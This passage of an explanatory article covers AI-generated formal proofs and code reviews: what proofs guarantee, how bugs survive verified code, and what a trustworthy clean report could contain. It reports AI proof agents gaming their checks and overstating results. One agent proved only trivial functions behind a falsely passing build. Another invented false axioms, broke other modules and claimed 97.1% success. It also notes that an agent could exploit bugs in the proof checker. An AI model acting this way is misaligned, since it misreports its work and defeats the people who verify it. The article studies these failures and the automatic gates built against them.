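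### Bugs that the proof attempts exposed

Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. An attempted proof can expose a bug in the same way as the mistyped i <= n did, because no valid proof exists for a program that breaks the theorem. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, lists some of them:

- A counter could fall below its minimum during decompression and make the program write outside its memory.
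- An image decoder failed only when it received about 64 MB of data and had more than 2 GB of memory.
- A program read out of bounds if it carried out file operations in a certain order.
- libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error made it possible to get round a function that restricts the loading of files.

The image decoder shows why proofs can succeed where fuzzing fails. Fuzzers favour small inputs because they run faster, so they rarely try anything near 64 MB. A proof can cover an input of 64 million bytes as easily as one of 64. But this bug was close to the theorem's size limit, and a similar bug that needed 70 MB would be outside the theorem.

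Proving that a program never crashes doesn't require finding the logic error, because a program can let a user load a forbidden file and still exit normally. Claude may have noticed the error while working out what the code does. Programs with valid no-crash proofs could still contain other logic errors of this kind.

Suppose someone planted seven bugs in one of these programs, each of which could make it crash on an input under 64 MB, and random testing missed five. A proof that the program never crashes on such inputs could not succeed while any of the seven remained, unless something in the trusted base was wrong. But it could succeed with all seven in place if they only made the program return wrong results.

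### Which sentence do the proofs justify?

For a library with one of these proofs, its users can say this:

> This RISC-V program, built from this version of the library and this fuzz test, exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. This holds when the program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on the researchers' model of Linux.

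This is a claim that a named class of flaw is absent under stated assumptions. It is far stronger than "a reviewer found nothing", but it doesn't justify several shorter sentences that people may want to write:

| Sentence | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|
| "The library has no bugs." | An XML library could lose half of every document and still exit normally. |
| "The library never crashes." | The fuzz test may not call every function or use every setting, and larger inputs are outside the theorem. |
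| "The library is safe in our server." | Servers often run several threads at once, and threads can interfere with one another. |
| "The copy on my phone has no memory errors." | The phone probably has another type of processor, so it runs a different compiled program, perhaps from a different version of the library. |

The proof is still good evidence for the claim about the phone. If both programs come from the same source code, a memory error in one will usually be in the other too. But this inference assumes that the compiler works correctly, an assumption the proof did not require.

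A proof almost eliminates the chance of a memory error that its theorem excludes, leaving only the chance of a mistake in the trusted base. It doesn't change the odds of a missing permission check, because the theorem doesn't cover that kind of bug.

The modelled programs are also "static", meaning each contains all its library code in one file. Many real applications load libraries from separate files when they start, so they may run with a different version of a library from the one in the proof.

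EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, specifications for those it couldn't prove, and parts of the trusted base that were not public before. Anyone can check the published proofs by running Rocq's kernel on them, and Anthropic has invited outsiders to do so. The article doesn't mention proofs for the programs that Claude repaired. A proof of a repaired program would cover only the repaired version, and users of the old version still have the bug until they update.

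A program without a proof may still be correct, since Claude might have failed to find the proof. The count of 239 successes leaves out the failed attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate.

### Proving more than the absence of crashes

A proof can cover what a program computes if somebody writes a stronger postcondition. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common data compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for its format. An implementation that never crashed but corrupted every file would satisfy the no-crash theorem but not this one.

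Google DeepMind did something similar for Signal, using a system called AlphaProof Code on the Arm build of libsignal, the library that contains the app's encryption. According to Tom's Hardware, AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on whether the compiled program follows its specification. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. Tom's Hardware exaggerates when it calls earlier proved programs "bulletproof", though it limits this to the inputs they control.

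Proofs of this kind also need upkeep, because a change to the code or the tools can invalidate them. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he had proved correct seven years earlier. It was still correct, but the latest version of the automatic prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer confirm it. Ochem, who works for AdaCore, a company that sells proof tools, estimated that repairing the proof would take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which has verified a cryptographic library, updates it cautiously because the audits take so long.

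Outside specialists are divided on how much AI-written proofs will achieve. In Inc. Russia's account, Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further defects in the code. Wilson sells a competing method, but he also has direct experience with formal verification. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, considers formal verification an important defence against attacks, though not a solution to every problem.

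June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft, a verification company, warn that developers may feel falsely secure when AI writes the specifications as well as the proofs. Claude wrote the specifications for the 239 entry points, but "exits normally on every input under 64 MB" is short enough for a person to understand and compare with the fuzz test. The warning applies more strongly to proofs like those for zlib and Signal, whose specifications have to describe a whole file format or encryption protocol, so mistakes are much easier to overlook.

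## How do bugs survive in proved code?

Programs with valid proofs still turn out to have bugs. Usually the theorem leaves out a property the program needs, or the bug is in code that the proof doesn't cover. Occasionally the proof checker itself is wrong.

### Specifications that leave the bug out

Specifications can be too weak, like the earlier sorting property that an empty list always satisfies. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small C library for linked lists. Its "push" function should add a number to the front of a list. One specification in the paper requires only that the caller has some well-formed list afterwards. The proof succeeds, but so would a proof for a version of push that emptied the list.

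The weakness appears when somebody tries to verify code that uses the library. Another function counts a list's elements with an ordinary C integer, which overflows above 2,147,483,647, so its specification requires a list no longer than that. A programmer who creates a list, pushes two numbers and counts them can't prove that the list is short enough, because push's specification allows it to return a list of three billion elements.

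A specification can also exclude a bug by requiring too much of the caller. Li and colleagues built Accord, a system in which AI models write specifications and proofs for C libraries. It proved memory safety for all 138 functions in an implementation of Classic McEliece, a method for exchanging secret keys. If the program runs short of random data while generating a key, part of the private key stays uninitialised, and a later comparison of keys may read that part. Accord's proof rules out this read by requiring callers not to compare keys in that state. Li and colleagues point out that this does not repair the defect, which remains in the proved code.

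They found a bug in a digital-signature module because a person asked why its generated specification included a similar condition. The specification required callers to choose an algorithm before supplying random data, but the code accepted the calls in either order. Before a caller chose an algorithm, the code expected 0 bytes of random data and accepted an empty buffer. Choosing the algorithm then raised the expected length to 16, and the next read ran past the end of the buffer. The library's developers have since removed the flaw.

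### Conditions that can never hold

If a precondition can never hold, the proof is called vacuous because it succeeds whatever the program does. Suppose the specification for the zero-counting function required both n ≤ len and n > len. No call satisfies both, so one could prove that every permitted call returns 7.

*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) looked for errors like this in aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures from Amazon Web Services. Amazon had published 169 small proofs about the library, covering more than 20,000 lines of code. The proofs used a bounded model checker, which turns a program into a logical formula and searches for inputs, up to a fixed size, that make an assertion fail. Priya and colleagues moved the proofs to other tools and found no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications.

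In a simplified version of one case, the proof checked a property only when a was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. No ordinary numbers satisfy both conditions, so the tool reported success without checking the property.

Vacuity detection finds such errors by checking that at least one run can reach each assertion. One way is to replace the assertion with a statement that is always false. If the tool still reports success, no run reaches the assertion, so the original success didn't show that the assertion holds. Amazon had relied on code coverage for this purpose, but some lines are unreachable for good reasons, so there is no obvious level of coverage that counts as a pass. The error may have gone unnoticed for several years.

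The method can miss bugs because compilers delete code that can never run, which may include the assertion that the tool should flag. Vacuity detection catches a precondition that excludes every input, but it misses one that excludes only the inputs with the bug. It wouldn't flag Accord's condition on comparing keys, for example, because many runs satisfy it. Priya and colleagues say they don't know what specification bugs remain.

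### Flaws outside the proof

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. By itself, this theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. It also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send the decompressor any data.

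*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt in April to break the program. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105.8 million runs. It found no memory errors in the code written in Lean, including the compression code, but it found two bugs in code that was either unproved or not written in Lean.

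A ZIP file of 156 bytes can trigger either bug by lying about the size of its contents:

- The code that unpacks archives had no theorems at all. It requests as much memory as the file claims to need, so a claim of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop.
- If the claimed size is 2^64 − 1, the flaw is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum wraps round to 23. It sets aside 23 bytes and then reads the file into them, writing past the end.

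The runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so none of those proofs could have exposed it.

The clean result for the Lean code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and fuzzers that check for crashes would miss a file that decompressed to the wrong text.

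CompCert relies on more parts that are trusted without proof than its correctness proof might suggest. The proof shows that when CompCert compiles a C program with no undefined behavior, the assembly code behaves as the source does. Yet CompCert has had bugs that could make it produce wrong code without warning. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) surveys the places where such errors could arise.

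Most of CompCert is written in Rocq, formerly called Coq. A tool converts that code to OCaml, and programmers link it with handwritten OCaml code. The proof assumes that the conversion and the OCaml compiler are correct. It also depends on how the converted and handwritten code interact. In one of the survey's examples, a programmer declares in Rocq that a function always returns at least 3, then links it to OCaml code that returns 0. Rocq accepts a proof that the program returns "true", but the program returns "false". Monniaux and Boulmé found no such declarations in CompCert.

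Test results are consistent with this account. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* notes that researchers who tested CompCert with randomly generated C programs in 2011 found bugs in its unproved front end but none in the optimisation stages that had proofs.

### Proofs about a model of the code

Provers often replace a function with a simpler stand-in to save computation, and the stand-in may behave differently. One of Amazon's proofs covered a procedure that steps through a hash table, a structure for looking up stored entries. The real "delete" function lowers the table's count of entries by one, but the stand-in left it unchanged. The proof was therefore about a table that the real code would never produce, and Priya and colleagues found that this mismatch hid an error in the specification.

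A library may also contain several versions of the same function. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used their AI system CryptoProver to verify an implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher. The proof covers the portable version but not the faster versions, which use a processor's vector instructions. If a computer uses one of the faster versions, the proof doesn't cover the code it runs.

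The gap can also come from translation. Hax, a tool from the company Cryspen, translates part of the Rust language into F*, a language for proofs. A theorem in F* is about the translation, and applies to the Rust program only if the translation is faithful. Kobeissi (2026) examines Hax in *Verification Facade* and describes the result as verification that "covers less than it appears to cover".

Google DeepMind avoided this gap in its proofs about Signal by working from the unmodified machine code. But the proofs still need a model of the processor. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that the specifications and the processor model, which are assumed to be correct, total about 26,000 lines.

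### When the checker is wrong

If a proof checker accepts one contradiction, it can be made to accept any theorem, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq. One such bug let users prove "false" from any type with more than 255 constructors (the alternatives in its definition).

Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in its kernel within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, and people who used the comparator tool to check untrusted proofs were safe, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The second bug did get past comparator, according to Lean's notes for the next release.

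It came to light through a false result about a famous problem. The Collatz conjecture is that the halving-and-tripling loop from Møller and Schwartzbach's textbook stops for every starting value. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains what went wrong:

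1. Lean lets people define types of data that contain other types. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a helper type.
2. If a parameter of the definition did not appear in any of its fields, the helper type omitted it.
3. The kernel checked only the helper type, so an invalid expression in the missing position escaped checking.
4. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression. The false proof avoided the front end by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

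The false proof in the Collatz file also passed a second checker, nanoda, which was written independently in Rust. Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that let the file through. A false proof can therefore pass two separately written checkers by exploiting a different bug in each, even if they are unlikely to share one. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

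How much a bug in the proof checker's kernel matters depends on who writes the proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers exploited one by accident, because the mistake would have to look innocent to readers of the code and produce wrong results too rarely for tests to catch. That argument is convincing for people who are trying to prove something true. It is less reassuring for an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts, because an attempt that exploits a bug would be accepted just as a valid proof would.

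Other parts of a proof system can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a nonsensical proof because of an error outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text. Many verifiers also rely on automatic solvers, which are large programs with bugs of their own. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in one solver, cvc5, could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

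### False success in AI-written proofs

An AI agent can also leave a proof unfinished in ways that look like success. Li and colleagues asked a general coding agent, OpenCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, to verify a library module for the SHA-256 and SHA-224 hash functions. The agent wrote specifications for all 25 of the module's functions, proved 11, and stopped by itself.

The 11 functions with proofs were the easy ones. Four were placeholders that only return an error code, five called one outside function each, and two passed their work to another function. None contained a loop, and none read or wrote memory directly. The functions that do the hashing had no proofs.

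The audit found further problems:

- The agent's build file named ten modules that it was supposed to write. Six didn't exist, but the build still reported success.
- Two specifications allowed a caller to pass an empty pointer, then promised a complete object at that address afterwards. No function that returns normally can keep that promise.
- The finished proofs relied on a lemma in the installed tools that somebody had marked as accepted without a proof.

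A second agent, which had a feature that kept it working towards a goal, proved 19 of the 25 before it paused. It left its gaps visible instead of marking them as accepted. But it had edited the specifications after compiling some of the proofs, so those proofs may no longer have matched the specifications. Accord, Li and colleagues' own system, finished all 25 using the same model, with about seven hours of human review. Li and colleagues ran each agent only once, on one module, so the comparison doesn't show how often agents fail in these ways.

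Sun and colleagues found that an early version of the CryptoProver agent overstated its results. They took a verified copy of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and replaced each proof with "admit()", a command that makes the verifier accept a step without proof. This left the agent 1,178 gaps to fill. After 451 rounds of work, which cost $1,452, it reported success on 97.1% of the library.

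A manual audit found 11 "proofs" that depended on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others. The model had been able to do the work, since it later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties when it started each with a fresh context, at a total cost of $45.

The instructions had forbidden both new axioms and broken modules, but nothing enforced the rule. Software did enforce a third rule, against changing the specification, and that one held for all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore turned their rules into eight automatic checks, which they call gates:

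| Gate | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Admit count | A passing run that has not closed any gap |
| Axiom drift | A new axiom |
| Specification drift | A change to the specification under proof |
| Sibling check | A proof that breaks another module |
| Tooling drift | Edits to the verifier's settings or the surrounding software |
| Git recovery | Reading source code out of the project's history, which still contains the original proofs |
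| Frozen edit | Changes to files that the experiment had fixed |
| Forbidden construct | Any other way to close a step without proving it |

With the gates in place and a newer model, CryptoProver wrote the library's internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for about $467. The verifier then confirmed 2,031 checks on a fresh machine with no errors.

The eight gates protect the proof against the agent, but they would not catch a mistake in the top-level specifications or the library of trusted facts, both of which humans supplied.

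### A dispute over verified cryptography

Experts do make such mistakes in specifications. Cryspen maintains libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that it has partly verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in these libraries that verification did not catch. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in Signal. In another, a message counter wrapped round to zero, so the program reused values that must never repeat. The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs.

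One of the four is a simple arithmetic error. ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging keys, compresses numbers by dividing them and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round, a program adds half the divisor before it divides. Compression divides by 3329, so it adds 1664. Decompression divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits kept, so it should add 2^(d−1). The specification added 1664 there too, so with d = 1 it decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0.

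The Rust code used the right formula. Kobeissi's company, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against a wrong definition. But code that computes 0 can't have a valid proof that it computes 832, so an attempt to complete the proof would have exposed the mistake. It survived because the build accepted that module without checking it. (Symbolic Software also overstates the disagreement a little. It claims that the two formulas differ on every input, but when d is 11 they agree on about two thirds of them.)

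Another of the four was a lemma that a function returning 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4095, returns only 0 or 1. Someone had apparently copied it from the 1-bit version. The build skipped slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that switched them on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied to Kobeissi's first findings the day Symbolic Software published them. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that bugs keep turning up in unverified stubs and wrappers, and that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also writes that every change has to pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips slow modules. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach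 Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, he later admitted to The Register, about the company's security notices, that "we did not do great with these advisories".

Both sides are partly right. In the two ML-KEM specification errors, the running code was correct, so Bhargavan's statement holds if "verified code" means the Rust program. But users had reason to think that a checker had accepted certain proofs when nobody had run them, which is a serious failure even if the code is correct. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, though the two projects differ in how they document what they have proved and whether they run the proofs automatically.

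### Counting defects inside and outside the proofs

Bhargavan also gives the record of HACL*, an older verified library that he helped to write and that Firefox and Linux use. Here it is beside the other projects:

| Project | In proved code, specifications or proofs | Outside the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| HACL*, 2017–2026 | 2, both in specifications | More than in specifications, mostly in C stubs |
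| libcrux and hpke-rs | 4, all in specifications or proofs | 9 |
| lean-zip | None found in 105.8 million runs | 2 |
| CompCert, 2011 tests | None found in the proved optimisation stages | Some in the front end |
| aws-c-common | Several in specifications, no new ones in the code | Not counted |

Every defect in the middle column came from either an error in what people asked the tools to prove or a proof the tools had never checked. None of these records includes a case where running code violated a correct specification even though a valid proof covered that code.

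The counts come from very different searches, and HACL*'s own maintainer supplied the HACL* figures, so their total would mean little. HACL* has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from proved code, and 1,800 lines of unproved C stubs. Users reported bugs in the stubs more often than anyone found them in the specifications, although the stubs make up little more than 1% of these lines.

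## What should a clean report give the person who relies on it?

Cryspen's documentation listed a module as verified although the build had skipped it, and a user could only have found this out by reading the build settings. Most people who rely on a clean report have a similar problem. They have minutes rather than days to decide whether to use the code, and they can't repeat the review.

### How people work with AI help

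In the best-known experiment on confidence, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) set short security-related coding tasks for 33 people with an assistant based on an early OpenAI model and 14 people without one. On four of the five tasks they analysed, the people with the assistant wrote less secure code. When asked to encrypt a text, 21% of them produced a secure solution, compared with 43% of the others. Yet on every task they rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. Among those with the assistant, people whose answers were insecure trusted it more than people whose answers were secure did.

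The sample was small, and 85% of the participants were students. When the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, the effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

A newer study of professional developers found that they were overconfident, but not that using an AI assistant made their code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 44 developers each did two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. On the harder task, logging in through Google, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91%. None of the assessed solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Yet when asked after each task whether they had solved it securely, only 8 of the 44 developers said they had not when working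 without Copilot, and 3 of 44 when working with it, a difference that could be chance.

Mousavi and colleagues then asked Copilot, in 38 of the saved conversations, to review the code and improve its security. On the simpler task, Copilot replaced an outdated encryption setting in 13 of 14 cases. On the Google task, it advised developers to store their passwords and keys more safely, but never mentioned three other protections that were missing from every solution. A developer who followed the advice would probably have thought the review was finished. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, so newer models may well find more.

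Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied a situation closer to that of someone reading a report. They had 29 developers review small programs containing 48 planted flaws. The developers did some reviews unaided and started others from a review by GPT-4. When they had the AI review, they kept 89% of its comments and looked mainly at the lines it pointed to. They reported more minor flaws than in the unaided reviews, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they were neither faster nor more confident.

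If people look only where a review points, a comment on line 40 can have the same effect as saying that lines 41 to 400 are clean. In a third version of the experiment, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted flaw and presented it as AI-written. Even this complete review saved the developers no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

### OpenAI's critic experiments

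In 2024 OpenAI tested whether a model could help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained the model, CriticGPT:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written so that it contained a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in review.
2. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
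3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the bug was.
4. OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that would rank highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also invented more bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, though. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

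So the people in these teams helped mostly by removing false alarms. A clean report has none to remove, so the reader could improve it only by finding something the model missed, which the contractors rarely tried to do.

In the same paper, OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the example with the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" examples without a critique, the rating dropped that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only examples it had flagged. Still, specific objections led people to find faults that they missed with a second look alone.

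Later work has been less encouraging about such teams. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people who judge AI output, concludes that it is hard to help them once they have seen the answer of a system that is usually right, as a good AI reviewer is.

None of these experiments gave people a report with no findings and measured how they used it. The evidence that a clean report makes people careless is therefore indirect, though consistent.

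### Auditors, accountants and EU law

Security auditors have long known that clients read too much into their reports. A published audit normally identifies the version of the code by its commit hash, the identifier that a version-control system gives to each saved state. It also lists the files in scope, gives the dates and the number of working days or weeks, and states that the review can't guarantee there are no further flaws. Readers can use each of these items to see the limits of the audit's claim. For example, if the live code has a different commit hash, the audit covered a different version.

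Accountants have a standard sentence for reporting that a limited check found nothing wrong. After a full audit, they give an opinion that a company's accounts are fairly presented. After a review, which consists mostly of asking questions and comparing figures, they state only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts are wrong. International standards for review engagements prescribe both the wording of this "negative assurance" and the work behind it. It is the second of the four readings of a clean verdict, a search of stated scope and effort that found nothing. Its meaning is fairly definite because the reader can look up what the work must include and a named firm signs it, whereas an AI reviewer's "no issues found" has no such standard or signature behind it.

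The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital parts, also sets a standard short of flawless software. Its first annex requires, on the basis of a risk assessment and where applicable, that products "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. As adopted, this requirement applies from 11 December 2027. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using started on 11 September 2026, and manufacturers must give a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of one.

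The word "known" makes the requirement possible to meet, but it also means that manufacturers could benefit from not looking for vulnerabilities. The Act counters this by separately requiring effective and regular security tests and reviews. A clean report from an AI reviewer may help show that a manufacturer did such a review, but it doesn't show that the product has no exploitable vulnerability, and the Act doesn't require that.

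### Euler Finance

Euler Finance ran a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain using smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money automatically. Several firms had audited its code over about two years. In March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from the service and later returned most of it.

Euler required every borrower's deposits to be worth more than their debts, and normally checked this whenever somebody moved money. The flaw was that this check was missing from donateToReserves, a function that let users give part of their deposit to Euler's reserves. Using borrowed funds, the attacker built up deposits of about 410 million against debts of about 390 million, then gave away about 100 million, which left his debts well above his deposits. Euler offered anyone who took over such an account a discount on its deposits, so he took it over from a second account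 and withdrew more than he had put in.

Whether the flaw was within the audited scope depends on the audit. The flawed function was added in a 2022 update. Omniscia, one of the auditing firms, later said it had not reviewed that update. Sherlock, which reviewed code and sold cover against losses, had reviewed the update but missed the flaw. It accepted a claim of $4.5 million.

The total number of audits was therefore almost useless to depositors, even though every earlier report could have been right about the code it covered. Depositors needed to know which report covered the current version, and whether that review had tested the new function for this particular rule. If a report gives the commit, depositors can check the version in minutes, but they can find out what was tested only if the reviewer wrote it down.

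### A model report

Here is what such a record could look like for an invented change. An online shop written in Rust adds a page where customers download their invoices, whole or in part. An AI reviewer finds nothing wrong and delivers this:

> The review of change 418 (invoice downloads) found no flaws but left one question open.
>
> 1. **Version:** commit 9f3c2a7, reviewed on 2 October 2026. The run finished normally.
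> 2. **Files read:** the 3 changed files and 11 others, listed by name.
> 3. **Flaws sought:** customers seeing each other's invoices, access to files outside the invoice folder, SQL injection, and reads past the end of a file.
> 4. **Suspicions tested:**
>    - Customer A might request B's invoice. This was dismissed because the database query on line 41 of invoices.rs must match both the invoice number and the customer's own number. A test logs in as A, requests B's invoice and gets "not found".
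>    - An invoice number such as "../../passwords" might reach another file. This was dismissed because line 17 of routes.rs accepts only digits. A test tries six such strings.
>    - The cache might give one customer's invoice to the next. This is still open. The page includes an instruction not to cache it, but the cache's own settings are on another machine.
> 5. **Not examined:** the cache's settings, the login library, and behaviour under heavy load.
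> 6. **Seeded bugs:** the review found 17 of 20 bugs that the shop's security team had planted in copies of this program (6 of 8 missing ownership checks, 8 of 8 file access and SQL injection bugs, and 3 of 4 range errors).
> 7. **Tests and fuzzing:** all 14 new tests pass and cover 96% of the branches in the changed code. The uncovered branches are listed. The code that works out which part of a file to send ran 40 million times on generated input without crashing or producing a range outside the file. Fuzzing ran for 120 minutes and found its last new path after 25.
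> 8. **Proved:** for all 64-bit values of "from", "to" and "size", the function clip returns a start and an end with 0 ≤ start ≤ end ≤ size. The proof assumes that the translation of clip into Lean is faithful, the compiler is correct, and the file doesn't shrink before the program reads it.

The person who approves the change doesn't have to read all 14 files. They can check a good deal of this quickly, but not everything:

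| Item | What a person can check in minutes | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Whether the commit matches the code about to go live | That the build really uses that commit |
| Files read | Whether a file they know to be important is missing | That the reviewer understood what it read |
| Flaws sought | Whether the list includes what the shop fears most | That the reviewer looked hard for each |
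| Suspicions tested | Whether the cited line is there, the test passes, and the test fails once the line is removed | That no other suspicion deserved a test |
| Not examined | The cache's settings, by asking whoever runs it | That the list of gaps is complete |
| Seeded bugs | The list of planted bugs against the reviewer's answers | That real flaws are about as easy to find |
| Tests and fuzzing | Whether the tests expect the right results, and what the fuzzer counts as a failure | That inputs nobody tried behave the same way |
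| Proof | Whether the one-line statement is the one they need, and whether Lean accepts the proof | The three assumptions |

The reviewer's suspicions are probably the most useful part of a clean report. Each is a claim about a particular line, so the reader can try to refute it. For example, the reader can remove the customer's number from the query and rerun the test in a minute. If the test still passes, it was never evidence that the query was safe. A reviewer that only noticed that the code looked safe would have no suspicions to list.

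The open question about the cache is about the kind of fault that let vinext serve one user's profile to another. Many review systems would drop the question because the reviewer can't show that anything is wrong. But the person who runs the cache can answer it right away if somebody asks.

The gap about heavy load is common too. Theori, a security company, had AI agents build 28 apps and then scanned them for vulnerabilities. The most common flaw, at 21% of findings, let an attacker exhaust a server's resources, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, explains that finding such flaws requires knowing how many requests a service should handle. That number is often not in the code, so an honest reviewer has to list it as unknown.

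The reader can use the seeded bugs to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose one change in ten like this one lacks an ownership check. With recall of 6 in 8, and ignoring false alarms, a clean verdict reduces that chance to about 2.7%. But with only eight seeded bugs, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 35% to 97%, so the remaining risk could be anything from 0.3% to 7%. The test that logs in as one customer and asks for another's invoice is better evidence here. It settles whether this page has the bug, but it doesn't cover the shop's other pages.

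The fuzzing figure needs the most care because it sounds impressive beside the other items but concerns only range errors, which the proof already excludes under its assumptions. By the 3/n rule, 40 million clean runs put the failure rate on generated input below about one in 13 million. The runs did not test who may download which invoice. They do provide some evidence about the compiled program, whose faithfulness to the source was an assumption of the proof.

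Who produces each item also matters. Sun and colleagues' proof agent broke written rules that no software enforced, and reported success. In the shop's case, the build system should fill in the commit, the test results and the outcome of the proof check. The security team should keep the planted bugs secret until the review is over. The reviewer then supplies only its suspicions and its list of gaps, which nobody else can provide.

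Nobody has shown that people would make better decisions with this report than with "no issues found". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, lists which evidence improves review as an open question. The candidates include validation logs, records of where code came from and written rationales. Tufano and colleagues' result suggests that readers may go through the three suspicions and never think of a fourth. Putting the list of what was not examined at the top might help.

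### Items that only look thorough

A longer report doesn't necessarily mean that the review caught more bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked several models for more comprehensive reviews. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, has 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later identified. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 50% more words when asked for a more comprehensive review, but its first five comments caught almost the same share of bugs as before. GPT-5.6 Sol caught about five percentage points more with the same request. Length was no guide when comparing models, as GPT-5 mini wrote longer reviews than GPT-5.6 Sol but caught fewer bugs.

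A list of the files a reviewer opened has a similar weakness. In 95.6% of runs, the agents opened the file that contained the bug. They commented on that file in 80.2% of runs and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. The list is useful for showing which files the reviewer can't have checked because it never opened them, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer would have noticed a flaw in a file it did open.

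A confidence score by itself gives the reader nothing to act on. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, for example, reported far more confidence in their code changes than the results justified. A score is informative only alongside a record of how often verdicts with that score were right. The number of agents that agreed is no better by itself, because agents can agree on a mistake, as when ten reviewers confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL.

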